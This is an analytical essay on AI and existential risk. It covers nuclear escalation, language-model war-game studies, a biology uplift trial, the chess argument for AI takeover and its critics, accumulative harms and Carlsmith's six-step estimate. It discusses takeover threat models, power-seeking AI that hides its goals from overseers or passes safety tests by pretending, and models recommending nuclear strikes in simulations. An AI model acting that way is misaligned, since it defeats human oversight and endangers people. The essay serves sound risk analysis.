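**Unauthorised access.** To hack into a missile silo and fire the missiles, an AI would have to get past isolated equipment, secret codes and the people who operate the weapons. An American land-based missile, for example, needs more than one officer to launch it. Disabling a command system is probably easier than taking it over, and could also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command systems and perhaps nuclear weapons themselves. A government that suddenly lost contact with its forces might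 conclude that a first strike had begun, but it might also wait, particularly if it had submarines at sea that could retaliate later.

**Help with weapon design.** AI might explain how to build a nuclear bomb, but the explanation would not supply the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs. Making either takes large industrial facilities that are expensive and hard to hide, so fissile material is much harder to get than knowledge. A state that already has these facilities could use AI to speed up its research. Martin lists advanced nuclear arms among the long-term dangers, behind engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. Even if someone new succeeded in building a bomb, this would add little existential risk directly, because one bomb could cause an existential catastrophe only by setting off a much larger war.

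**Fear of a rival's AI.** A nuclear-armed state is relatively safe from attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, so that a preventive strike would carry less risk of retaliation. Each nuclear power would then have to assume that it might lose its arsenal, and it might decide to attack while it still could. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a small lead in AI could grow quickly, because better AI helps its owner develop AI faster. This danger could remain even if an agreement between states solved the problem of loss of control.

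A successful first strike must destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once. One missed submarine could still devastate the attacker's cities, and the defender can respond to better surveillance by moving or hiding its weapons. A frightened state also has less desperate options, such as sabotage or negotiation. But fear of a rival's AI could lead to war without a malfunction, a hostile AI or access to anyone's weapons, even if the rival's AI works less well than people fear. This is therefore probably the way AI could most increase the annual probability of war, although the case for it rests on arguments about incentives and nobody has measured the effect.

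### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't run a trial of nuclear war, so they put language models into war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which one model played all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear action in any of the three starting scenarios. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear actions made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of the total. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once explained an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the work an illustrative proof of concept, and the models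 they tested are now several generations old.

Payne's study, published in February 2026, used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option that the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war. No model made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions.

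GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. A developer who tested it only in open-ended games might have thought it was reliably cautious.

The 95% figure made the study sound more alarming than it is. Payne counted any action at or above tactical use on his ladder, which places the threat of a strategic strike above tactical use, so some of what he counted as use may have been threats. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated more, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but a model that kept escalating may simply have been playing well. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

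Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models an even stronger incentive to strike. Only one of its two fictional countries had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game without any risk of retaliation. The first nine rounds of escalation were scripted, and the models decided only the tenth. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Recommendations that vary with the language used are a poor guide to what a model would do in a real crisis.

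Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and put every version of each scenario to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, while threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model. When the model was advising North Korea, 31% of its answers on average were threats or strikes, compared with 10% when it was advising the United States. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and about a quarter of the prompts received both nuclear and non-nuclear answers from the same model.

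Payne's 95% and this 2% differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of decisions, each independent of the others, nearly half of games that long would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent that fought back. A low rate per answer is therefore not very reassuring if a government consults the system throughout a long crisis.

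None of these studies measures added risk, because that would require knowing what people would have done in the same position. The closest comparison comes from a simulated conflict between the United States and China that Lamparth and colleagues ran in 2024. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but the game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers to their own scenarios. The simulations give some reason to think a government relying on a language model's advice would be more likely to threaten nuclear war. They can't show how much more likely, or whether any government would rely on one.

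### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged, in varying words, to leave any decision about using nuclear weapons to people. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, have not made such a pledge.

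Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the American and Chinese commitment when they met in Peru in November 2024. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) describes it as the first of its kind between the two countries, but says it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

Later statements have been broader and vaguer. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI development should always remain under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had already announced that he did not intend to negotiate limits. The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed a system for notifying each other. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, when the leaders met again in China in November,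 they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and its report does not mention nuclear weapons.

India restated its position at the United Nations on 19 October. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) quotes India's delegate, Manish Tewari, as saying "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control raises real questions.

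These promises cover the final decision to launch. They make it less likely that any of the seven states would hand that decision to a machine, which was already unlikely. They do not stop a government from using AI to detect missiles, assess an enemy's intentions or draw up the options, and a person could approve a strike because of a false AI warning without breaking them. They also do not affect a war that begins because one state fears another's AI. A critic can fairly cite the promises against the risk of an AI with launch authority, but they are weak evidence against the other routes.

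### Which input matters most

The table changes the illustrative case one assumption at a time. None of its numbers are forecasts.

| Assumption changed | Added existential risk over 25 years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None: AI raises the annual risk from 1% to 1.2%, and 1% of wars are existential | 0.04 |
| AI doubles the annual risk to 2% | 0.17 |
| AI lowers the annual risk to 0.9% | −0.02 |
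| 0.1% of wars are existential | 0.004 |
| 10% of wars are existential | 0.38 |
| AI leaves the annual risk at 1%, but raises the existential share of wars from 1% to 2% | 0.22 |

The estimate depends most on the share of nuclear wars that would be existential catastrophes. If that share is 1%, AI could make a nuclear war certain within 25 years and still add only 0.78 percentage points of existential risk. Because this already assumes that war is certain, anyone who claims a larger increase has to argue that the war would be worse. The share is very uncertain because it depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

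The simple formula assumes that AI doesn't change this share, which is why the last row of the table needs a fuller version:

added existential risk = (probability with AI × existential share with AI) − (probability without AI × existential share without AI)

An advocate could raise the estimate of nuclear risk most by arguing that a war is more likely to prove existential if a hostile AI started it and outlasts it. But that argument is mostly about hostile AI, and nuclear weapons contribute only part of the danger. Without hostile AI, the advocate's best argument is that fear of a rival's AI raises the annual probability of nuclear war.

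A critic would set the share at 0.1% or less, arguing that people in distant countries would survive and eventually rebuild. A critic might also argue that better warning systems make AI a net benefit, which would make the result negative. The subject would still be important with either change. In the starting case, AI adds almost 4 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

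### Biology, where researchers have measured a difference

Researchers can test part of the biological danger directly by giving AI to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. A random half could use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

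The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, but so few people succeeded that the result is consistent with a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

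Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

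People often explain such results by tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to put into words. If making a pathogen depends on tacit knowledge, a chatbot can't supply the most important part. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published seven weeks before the trial's results, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments built on this idea create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that AI can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

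The trial supports each side on a different point. Accurate instructions did not turn most novices into competent virologists, so testing what a model can write is a poor way to measure what its users can do. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching. But more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of explicit knowledge, which better models could correct without improving users' manual skills. The trial's low success rate is therefore weak evidence about newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

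The trial's conditions also differed from those an attacker would face. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, and few were probably as determined as the man in Brent and McKelvey's example. A trained biologist might also gain more from AI than a novice, because she could recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

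AI could also add risk by persuading more people to try to make a pathogen. If each attempt had, say, a 1% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and twenty would give 18.2%. Doubling the number of attempts would therefore nearly double the danger, even if AI helped no one in the laboratory. A trial can't detect this effect, because the organisers decide how many people take part.

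## Deciding whether a specific scenario is needed

Each estimate of added risk above starts from a specific route, such as a false missile warning or a virus that novices assemble. Many people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster think this is the wrong place to start. They compare humanity to a beginner playing the world chess champion. Anyone can predict that the beginner will lose without predicting the moves. If the comparison holds, ruling out nuclear war does little to lower the risk, because a sufficiently capable AI would defeat humanity some other way.

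### The argument from chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought this reasoning to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than the path to it. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a champion can predict that she will lose, but not which moves will beat her. If she could foresee all of the champion's moves, she would play as well as the champion, so her failure to foresee them is no evidence that she will avoid losing.

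Chess players can even say how confident to be. In the standard rating system, the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 800 points gives 0.99, and a world champion stands further than that above an ordinary club player.

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. **Advantage.** AI systems far outperform people at whatever decides the conflict.
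2. **Conflict.** The systems have goals that people would try to stop, and they pursue those goals anyway.
3. **Means.** The systems have, or can get, enough access to the world to turn their abilities into results.

If all three are true, people probably lose control, by a route that nobody can name in advance.

The AI's advantage has to be over humanity as a whole, including its institutions and machines, because it would not be facing a single person. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that use people and AI, distinguishes a "supercompetent" AI, which beats every person in every productive field, from a superintelligent one, which must outdo every blend of human abilities, including the ability to coordinate work. An AI could therefore reason better than every scientist and still be bad at running a large project.

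Rob Bensinger, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), expects AI that can do all of science to overtake people immediately or very soon. People can barely multiply two long numbers in their heads, and evolution never selected them for physics, but engineers can optimise a machine for physics and run it on more computers. Bensinger also cites Go, in which AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within a year, though he admits the example is not representative.

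On conflict, Bensinger asks the reader to imagine picking a random plan from all those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as quickly building a working computer copy of a human brain. He thinks carrying out most of these plans would kill everyone, because gathering resources and removing opponents helps almost any plan. The comparison between a random plan and a trained AI is doubtful, because developers train their systems on human writing and reward behaviour they like, which is far from random. Bensinger replies that a system can imitate people without resembling them inside, just as a good model of clouds is not a cloud.

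The premise about means is the easiest to overlook. One thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, assumes that the AI can seize what it needs. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models this assumption mathematically. In the model, the AI has to spend resources to gain power, so it must take enough from weak people before it can take anything from strong ones. People would have a chance to stop it during those early steps, unless the steps looked harmless. An AI that earned its first money through legal work, for example, might not alarm anyone.

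Bensinger's tweet-length summary of the danger begins with AI that is likely to far exceed human scientific ability, "conferring a decisive advantage". That phrase is the summary's only premise about the means by which AI could cause harm. Someone can agree that AI will be brilliant at science and still doubt that this would give it a decisive advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless spend the middle of their book on one scenario, in which an AI called Sable defeats humanity. They include it for readers who can't picture how this could happen, and don't claim that events would unfold this way. The scenario illustrates the book's argument, which still rests on its premises.

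Bensinger quotes an observer, Jack Rabuck, who noticed Dwarkesh Patel and Yudkowsky talking past each other on this question in a long interview. Patel, the interviewer, treated human extinction as the result of many steps, any of which might fail. Yudkowsky treated human survival that way, and Soares similarly claims that there are many routes to ruin. When Patel pressed for predictions, Yudkowsky answered that reasoning to the end point did not let him predict the path. That answer is consistent, but a theory that predicts only the final result gives people little chance to test it beforehand, so they have to test its premises instead.

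### Where the comparison breaks down

The rules of chess provide both the conflict and the means by giving the players opposite aims, equal armies and control of their own pieces. Chess therefore supports the inference from the premises to the conclusion, but gives no reason to believe the premises about AI.

Some of the differences favour the more capable opponent. Chess has fixed rules, so even a beginner knows which moves are legal. Outside chess, a more capable opponent might do something that the weaker side did not know was possible, as the first users of firearms did. But people also have options that a chess player lacks, such as deciding not to build the AI or cutting off its electricity during a conflict.

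In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with nearly all the land, factories, weapons and legal authority. Whether they would win depends on how large a lead in skill is needed to overcome that advantage. In chess, a grandmaster who starts without her queen will still beat most beginners, but she would lose to another grandmaster. Chess players know roughly how much skill makes up for a missing piece because they have experience and ratings based on many games. There is no such record for humanity and a superintelligence, so the gap in skill between them can't be calculated in the same way.

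Chess also has a defined win, and one player's win is the other's loss. An AI with goals unlike ours might instead get most of what it wanted through trade, leaving people alive and in charge of their own affairs. On the other hand, it would not need a victory as complete as checkmate, since making itself impossible to switch off could be enough.

Another objection is that chess is unlike most real tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that machines dominate chess because human slowness matters so much there. They think that in most real tasks speed matters little and chance limits how well anyone can do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

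The writer Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant trained teams with data and simple software, not the unaided brain. They think such teams can already get nearly everything out of the available evidence. New systems can test these predictions. The predictions also allow for chess-like tasks elsewhere. Finding flaws in software is plausibly one, because an attacker can often inspect the code, try thousands of ideas and see at once which work.

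### What thinking alone cannot achieve

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes existential risk from superintelligence seriously, sorts the obstacles into intellectual, resource and experimental barriers in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023).

An intellectual barrier exists when the right idea is hard for any mind to find. For example, some mathematical problems have answers that are easy to check but extremely hard to discover, and a superintelligence might struggle with them too. Nielsen notes that even a mind far beyond ours could still be very far from knowing everything.

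A resource barrier exists where the work requires material or equipment. The physicists who found the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator. Their intelligence helped them design better detectors, so a cleverer team may need less equipment, but it will rarely be able to work without any.

An experimental barrier exists where the answer depends on facts that people have to observe. In Nielsen's example, someone with a perfect theory of physics and a computer of unlimited power still couldn't work out that human cells use DNA, because that depends on how life happened to evolve. The barrier is much lower where people already have an accurate theory. For example, mathematicians relied mostly on thinking to invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages.

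All three barriers apply to nuclear weapons. Breaking well-designed launch codes is an intellectual problem that may be too hard for any computer. Building a weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is a resource barrier. Fooling a government into launching requires knowledge of how particular officers would react to a particular alarm. An AI could learn that only by observing people or experimenting on them, and failed attempts might expose the AI.

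These barriers slow an AI down and force it to act where people might see it, but it might still succeed. It could hire people to run its experiments, or do useful research openly while learning what it needed. Nielsen himself remains extremely concerned, partly because he expects that a superintelligence could make many discoveries by thinking through existing theories.

### Critics who ask "how exactly?"

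People often reply to the chess argument by asking how, exactly, AI would kill everyone. The exchange often goes in a circle. Someone suggests swarms of microscopic machines, a critic explains why they are implausible, and the first person answers that the argument didn't depend on the details.

The critics have a serious case, because a plan to kill everyone would meet practical problems at every stage, and RAND's work shows how hard the last survivors would be to reach. Published stories about AI takeover also tend to reuse a few methods, such as engineered pathogens, missiles, drones and the loss of food and water. If these are the most likely methods, people can study them and defend against them, whereas a warning that names no method doesn't tell them what to study or defend against.

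Someone who accepts the chess argument can answer that a warning may be correct even if it does not help a vaccine maker decide what to prepare for. It may also support measures that do not depend on how the harm would occur, such as delaying the most capable systems, testing their goals or restricting their access to machinery. The critics are right that specific defences require specific scenarios. For example, a government deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA needs a scenario that involves synthetic DNA.

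Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, call most accounts of loss of control vague and *a priori* (based on reasoning rather than observation). They complain that safety researchers show that disaster is conceivable but don't explain how an AI with the wrong goals would do large-scale damage. They also fear that readers of such work might conclude that, without a sudden leap in AI ability, there is time to wait for clearer signs, which they think would be a mistake.

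They instead describe a concrete danger, in which a government builds an autonomous cyber weapon to threaten a rival's electricity, fuel and water, and then loses control of it. No part of this scenario requires superintelligence. In 2025 they judged that separate AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack, and that the main gap was a reliable way to direct an operation to completion. Unlike a rogue tank, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, software needs neither and can copy itself.

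The example is much easier to act on than the chess argument, because engineers can give power stations and waterworks manual backups. But Dubber and Lazar claim only a catastrophic risk, a category that includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at its lower end. Getting from ruined infrastructure to extinction or permanent loss of control would take more steps, which the general argument is meant to cover. Their complaint is strongest against people who treat a conceivable outcome as probable, and weaker against Bensinger, who gives reasons for each premise. He also rejects waiting as firmly as they do, calling it "a lethal sort of methodology" to worry only after experiments have proved the danger.

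### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize the premise about means. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, modern people are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

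Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that AI must gain power as a result. Loss of control requires a capable system to gain power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop such a system from gaining power, so they try to make its goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. Operators can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. In the follow-up essay, they add that many limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if launching a missile takes more than one officer, that would still be true after an AI became ten times more intelligent.

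Patel, the interviewer who had pressed Yudkowsky about the path, reached a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Patel points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that physicists do not run the world. Power comes largely from authority and trust, which get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although a country with many inventors like him built a global empire.

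Defenders of the chess argument reply that an AI can use human tools too. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), attributes human power to mental abilities combined with inherited culture and technology, and an AI trained on human writing inherits much of both. A reader of Patel's essay commented that AI also need not act as a single genius, because thousands of nearly identical copies could cooperate. That is possible, but the copies would have to work well together. *Organizing Intelligence* treats this as a separate property, in which the output per member of a firm staffed only by AI keeps rising without limit as the firm grows.

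People might also give an AI the authority and trust it lacks. Patel does not deny that AI could seek power, and he expects automated firms to outcompete other firms by ordinary commercial means. If so, AI systems could acquire money, contracts and control of machinery without stealing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their argument is a good reason to expect companies to restrict systems that fail visibly, but it does not apply to a system that works reliably for years before misusing its access, because its owners would have good reason to keep expanding that access.

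Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI alone would be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. The comparison is fair as long as the AI assistants serve the people. If the assistants had the same unwanted goals as the system they were guarding against, people could not count on their help. This reply to the premise about advantage therefore depends partly on the premise about conflict.

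*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they understate AI's impact, but even it grants that adoption is slow where safety is critical. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is harder to apply to nuclear war because they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Armies work in secret and may accept a poorly tested system if they think a rival is about to field one. Still, the distinction between capability and power shows that an AI with the advantage doesn't necessarily have the means, so anyone who makes the chess argument has to defend both claims.

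### Routes that people can describe

Nielsen points out a problem for both sides. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, following it does not require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have the same trouble when they write characters much cleverer than themselves.

The difficulty of giving a specific scenario weakens confident warnings about superintelligence. If an advocate fully describes a route to catastrophe, people could follow it without superintelligence, and others could anticipate and block it. If she leaves out the crucial step, she is asking listeners to trust that something would fill the gap. She may also have a decent reason to stay vague, since publishing a working recipe would be dangerous. And a convincing warning may prevent what it predicts. Nielsen suggests that if someone in the 1940s had shown convincingly that nuclear bombs would set the atmosphere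 on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build and use them.

This problem affects confident dismissals just as much. A critic who refutes every known route to catastrophe hasn't addressed the routes nobody has thought of, which are the subject of the chess argument. Nielsen asks whether there is a cheap and simple way to destroy the world, one that a bright teenager could follow in a month with $10,000. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, and nobody knows it. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes evolved a new kind of photosynthesis, filled the air with oxygen and probably poisoned much of the life then on Earth. Even if a cheap and simple method exists, Nielsen says it is by no means obvious whether AI could find it.

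His point needs qualifying, because people can often describe what a step must achieve without being able to carry it out. In 1960 nobody could land a person on the Moon, but engineers could estimate roughly how much fuel it would take. Similarly, a biologist can partly assess a scenario that includes "design a pathogen with these properties" by considering whether the properties conflict and what equipment the work would need.

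Critics can also argue from limits that apply whatever plan a superintelligence chooses. It could not break the laws of physics. It also could not detonate more warheads than exist, so RAND's finding about nuclear weapons would hold even if the choice of targets were surprising. An argument based on such a limit is much stronger than "I can't see how it would do that", but it applies only to the hazard being limited. The number of existing warheads, for example, does not limit the harm from a weapon that no one has invented.

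### Harms that accumulate

Both the chess argument and the demand for a route assume an opponent who defeats humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "decisive" kind of catastrophe with an "accumulative" kind that needs no opponent. In the second kind, AI causes many smaller harms, such as false information, job losses, surveillance and cyberattacks. Society could recover from each alone, but together they weaken the institutions that help it absorb shocks. Eventually a modest shock causes failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation collapses permanently.

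A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if no single harm is enough to cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that a society relies on five systems: power, food, banking, courts and news. It can cope with three failing at once, but not four. If each system independently has a 20% chance of failing in a given decade, the chance that at least four fail is 0.7%. If AI raises each system's chance of failure to 30%, the chance that at least four fail rises to 3.1%. A 50% increase in each system's chance of failure therefore more than quadruples the chance of collapse. Real systems also depend on one another (banks, for example, can't operate for long without electricity), which would make joint failure more likely.

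A critic who examined the five dangers separately would correctly find that none was existential, but might wrongly conclude that they were safe in combination. Considering nuclear war separately could lead to the same mistake. A nuclear war that a world with sound institutions would recover from might permanently damage one whose institutions had already decayed. If AI had caused that decay, it would have raised the chance that a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, without making nuclear war more likely.

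The weak point of the accumulative hypothesis is its claim that a collapse would be permanent. New societies have risen after past collapses, so an advocate has to explain why nobody would rebuild this time. Kasirzadeh uses the idea of a critical threshold but leaves it to others to work out where it lies. AI could also make the same systems sturdier, for example by detecting cyberattacks or forecasting food shortages. At present the hypothesis gives researchers good reason to study how harms interact, but it is a poor basis for any particular estimate of existential risk.

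Gradual change could also end in loss of control without a collapse or an attack by any AI system. Dubber and Lazar describe work by Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", in which AI outperforms people in one role after another until the economy, culture and government no longer depend on people. Evidence for this would be a steady decline in how much institutions need human workers, voters and officials.

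### Evidence that could replace a scenario

Someone who can't or won't name a route can still offer evidence for the premises of the chess argument.

| Premise | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | AI beats skilled teams that have their own AI tools, on long and messy real tasks | Such teams keep winning, whatever AI scores on tests |
| Conflict | Systems pursue the same unwanted aim in many settings and conceal it from overseers | Unwanted behaviour disappears once the instructions are clear |
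| Means | AI systems control money, accounts or machinery that people can't quickly take back | Each system has narrow access, and people can switch it off at little cost |

Measurements of specific capabilities bear on the premise about advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking particular skills, including sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research, instead of asking whether AI has reached "general intelligence". Abilities develop unevenly, and in 2024, models that solved hard physics problems could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". An AI could therefore be dangerous in one field while failing at something a child can do, and success in one field does not establish an advantage in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when AI agents reach important thresholds, but they warn in their follow-up essay that reaching one is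 not always enough to change the world.

An AI system's goals bear on the premise about conflict, but they are harder to measure because researchers have to infer them from behaviour. A system that breaks a rule once may have misunderstood it. The evidence for a goal is stronger if the system keeps working towards the same end after researchers change the wording, the task and the apparent chance of getting caught. The behaviour of AI agents in the incidents of 2026 matters mainly for the premise about conflict.

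The premise about means depends partly on which resources an AI can access, and people can check that without knowing what the AI would do. They can list the accounts, laboratories, factories and weapons that a system can reach, then find out how quickly its owners could withdraw that access and what they would lose. For nuclear weapons, they would list the AI used in warning systems, planning tools and communications, and find out how well officers could work without it. Governments keep most of this secret, so outsiders have to judge the premise largely from official promises.

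## Combining scenarios into one probability

The chess argument is conjunctive, meaning that it needs all three of its premises, so doubt about any one of them lowers the probability of its conclusion. A disjunctive argument offers several routes to the same conclusion and needs only one of them to work. People build total estimates in both ways, and the choice affects the answer because extra steps in a conjunctive argument tend to lower the total, while extra routes in a disjunctive one tend to raise it.

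### Six steps that must all hold

In April 2021, while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which makes a conjunctive estimate of the probability that certain AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considered make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and hacking. He divided the question into six steps.

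| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Probability that all steps so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
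| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure in the middle column assumes that the earlier steps have come true. The 65% for step 4, for example, is the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage if developers have strong reasons to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. The overall chance of that much damage is 13.5%.

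Carlsmith gave his lowest figures to steps 3 and 5. On step 3, he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless the systems successfully pretended to be safe. On step 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the loss of all human power. People might well respond in time to damage on that scale.

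In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new figures for the separate steps, but a modest change of view could double the total. Someone who took steps 1 and 2 as certain and left the rest alone would get:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

Step 1 was a forecast of half a century of AI progress, and given recent advances, many people would now put its probability well above 65%.

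Carlsmith called the product a lower bound, because AI could seize power before 2070 without all six steps holding. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to do so. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. His 5% figure also leaves out misuse and failures in which the AI does not seek power, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. It excludes, for example, a nuclear war that began with a false AI warning and a pathogen that someone made with a chatbot's help.

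The product is also very sensitive to its inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small changes compound, so raising each of the first five figures by a tenth (65% to 71.5%, and so on) increases the result from 5.1% to 8.3%.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects that a single product hides this uncertainty. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. Such a claim can be compatible with a higher average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 41%. The average is 5%, although the risk is probably only 1%. The average is still the better guide to whether to take precautions, since 4.1 of the 5 percentage points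 come from the unlikely, dangerous case. But there is good reason to find out which case is the real one before paying for expensive measures.

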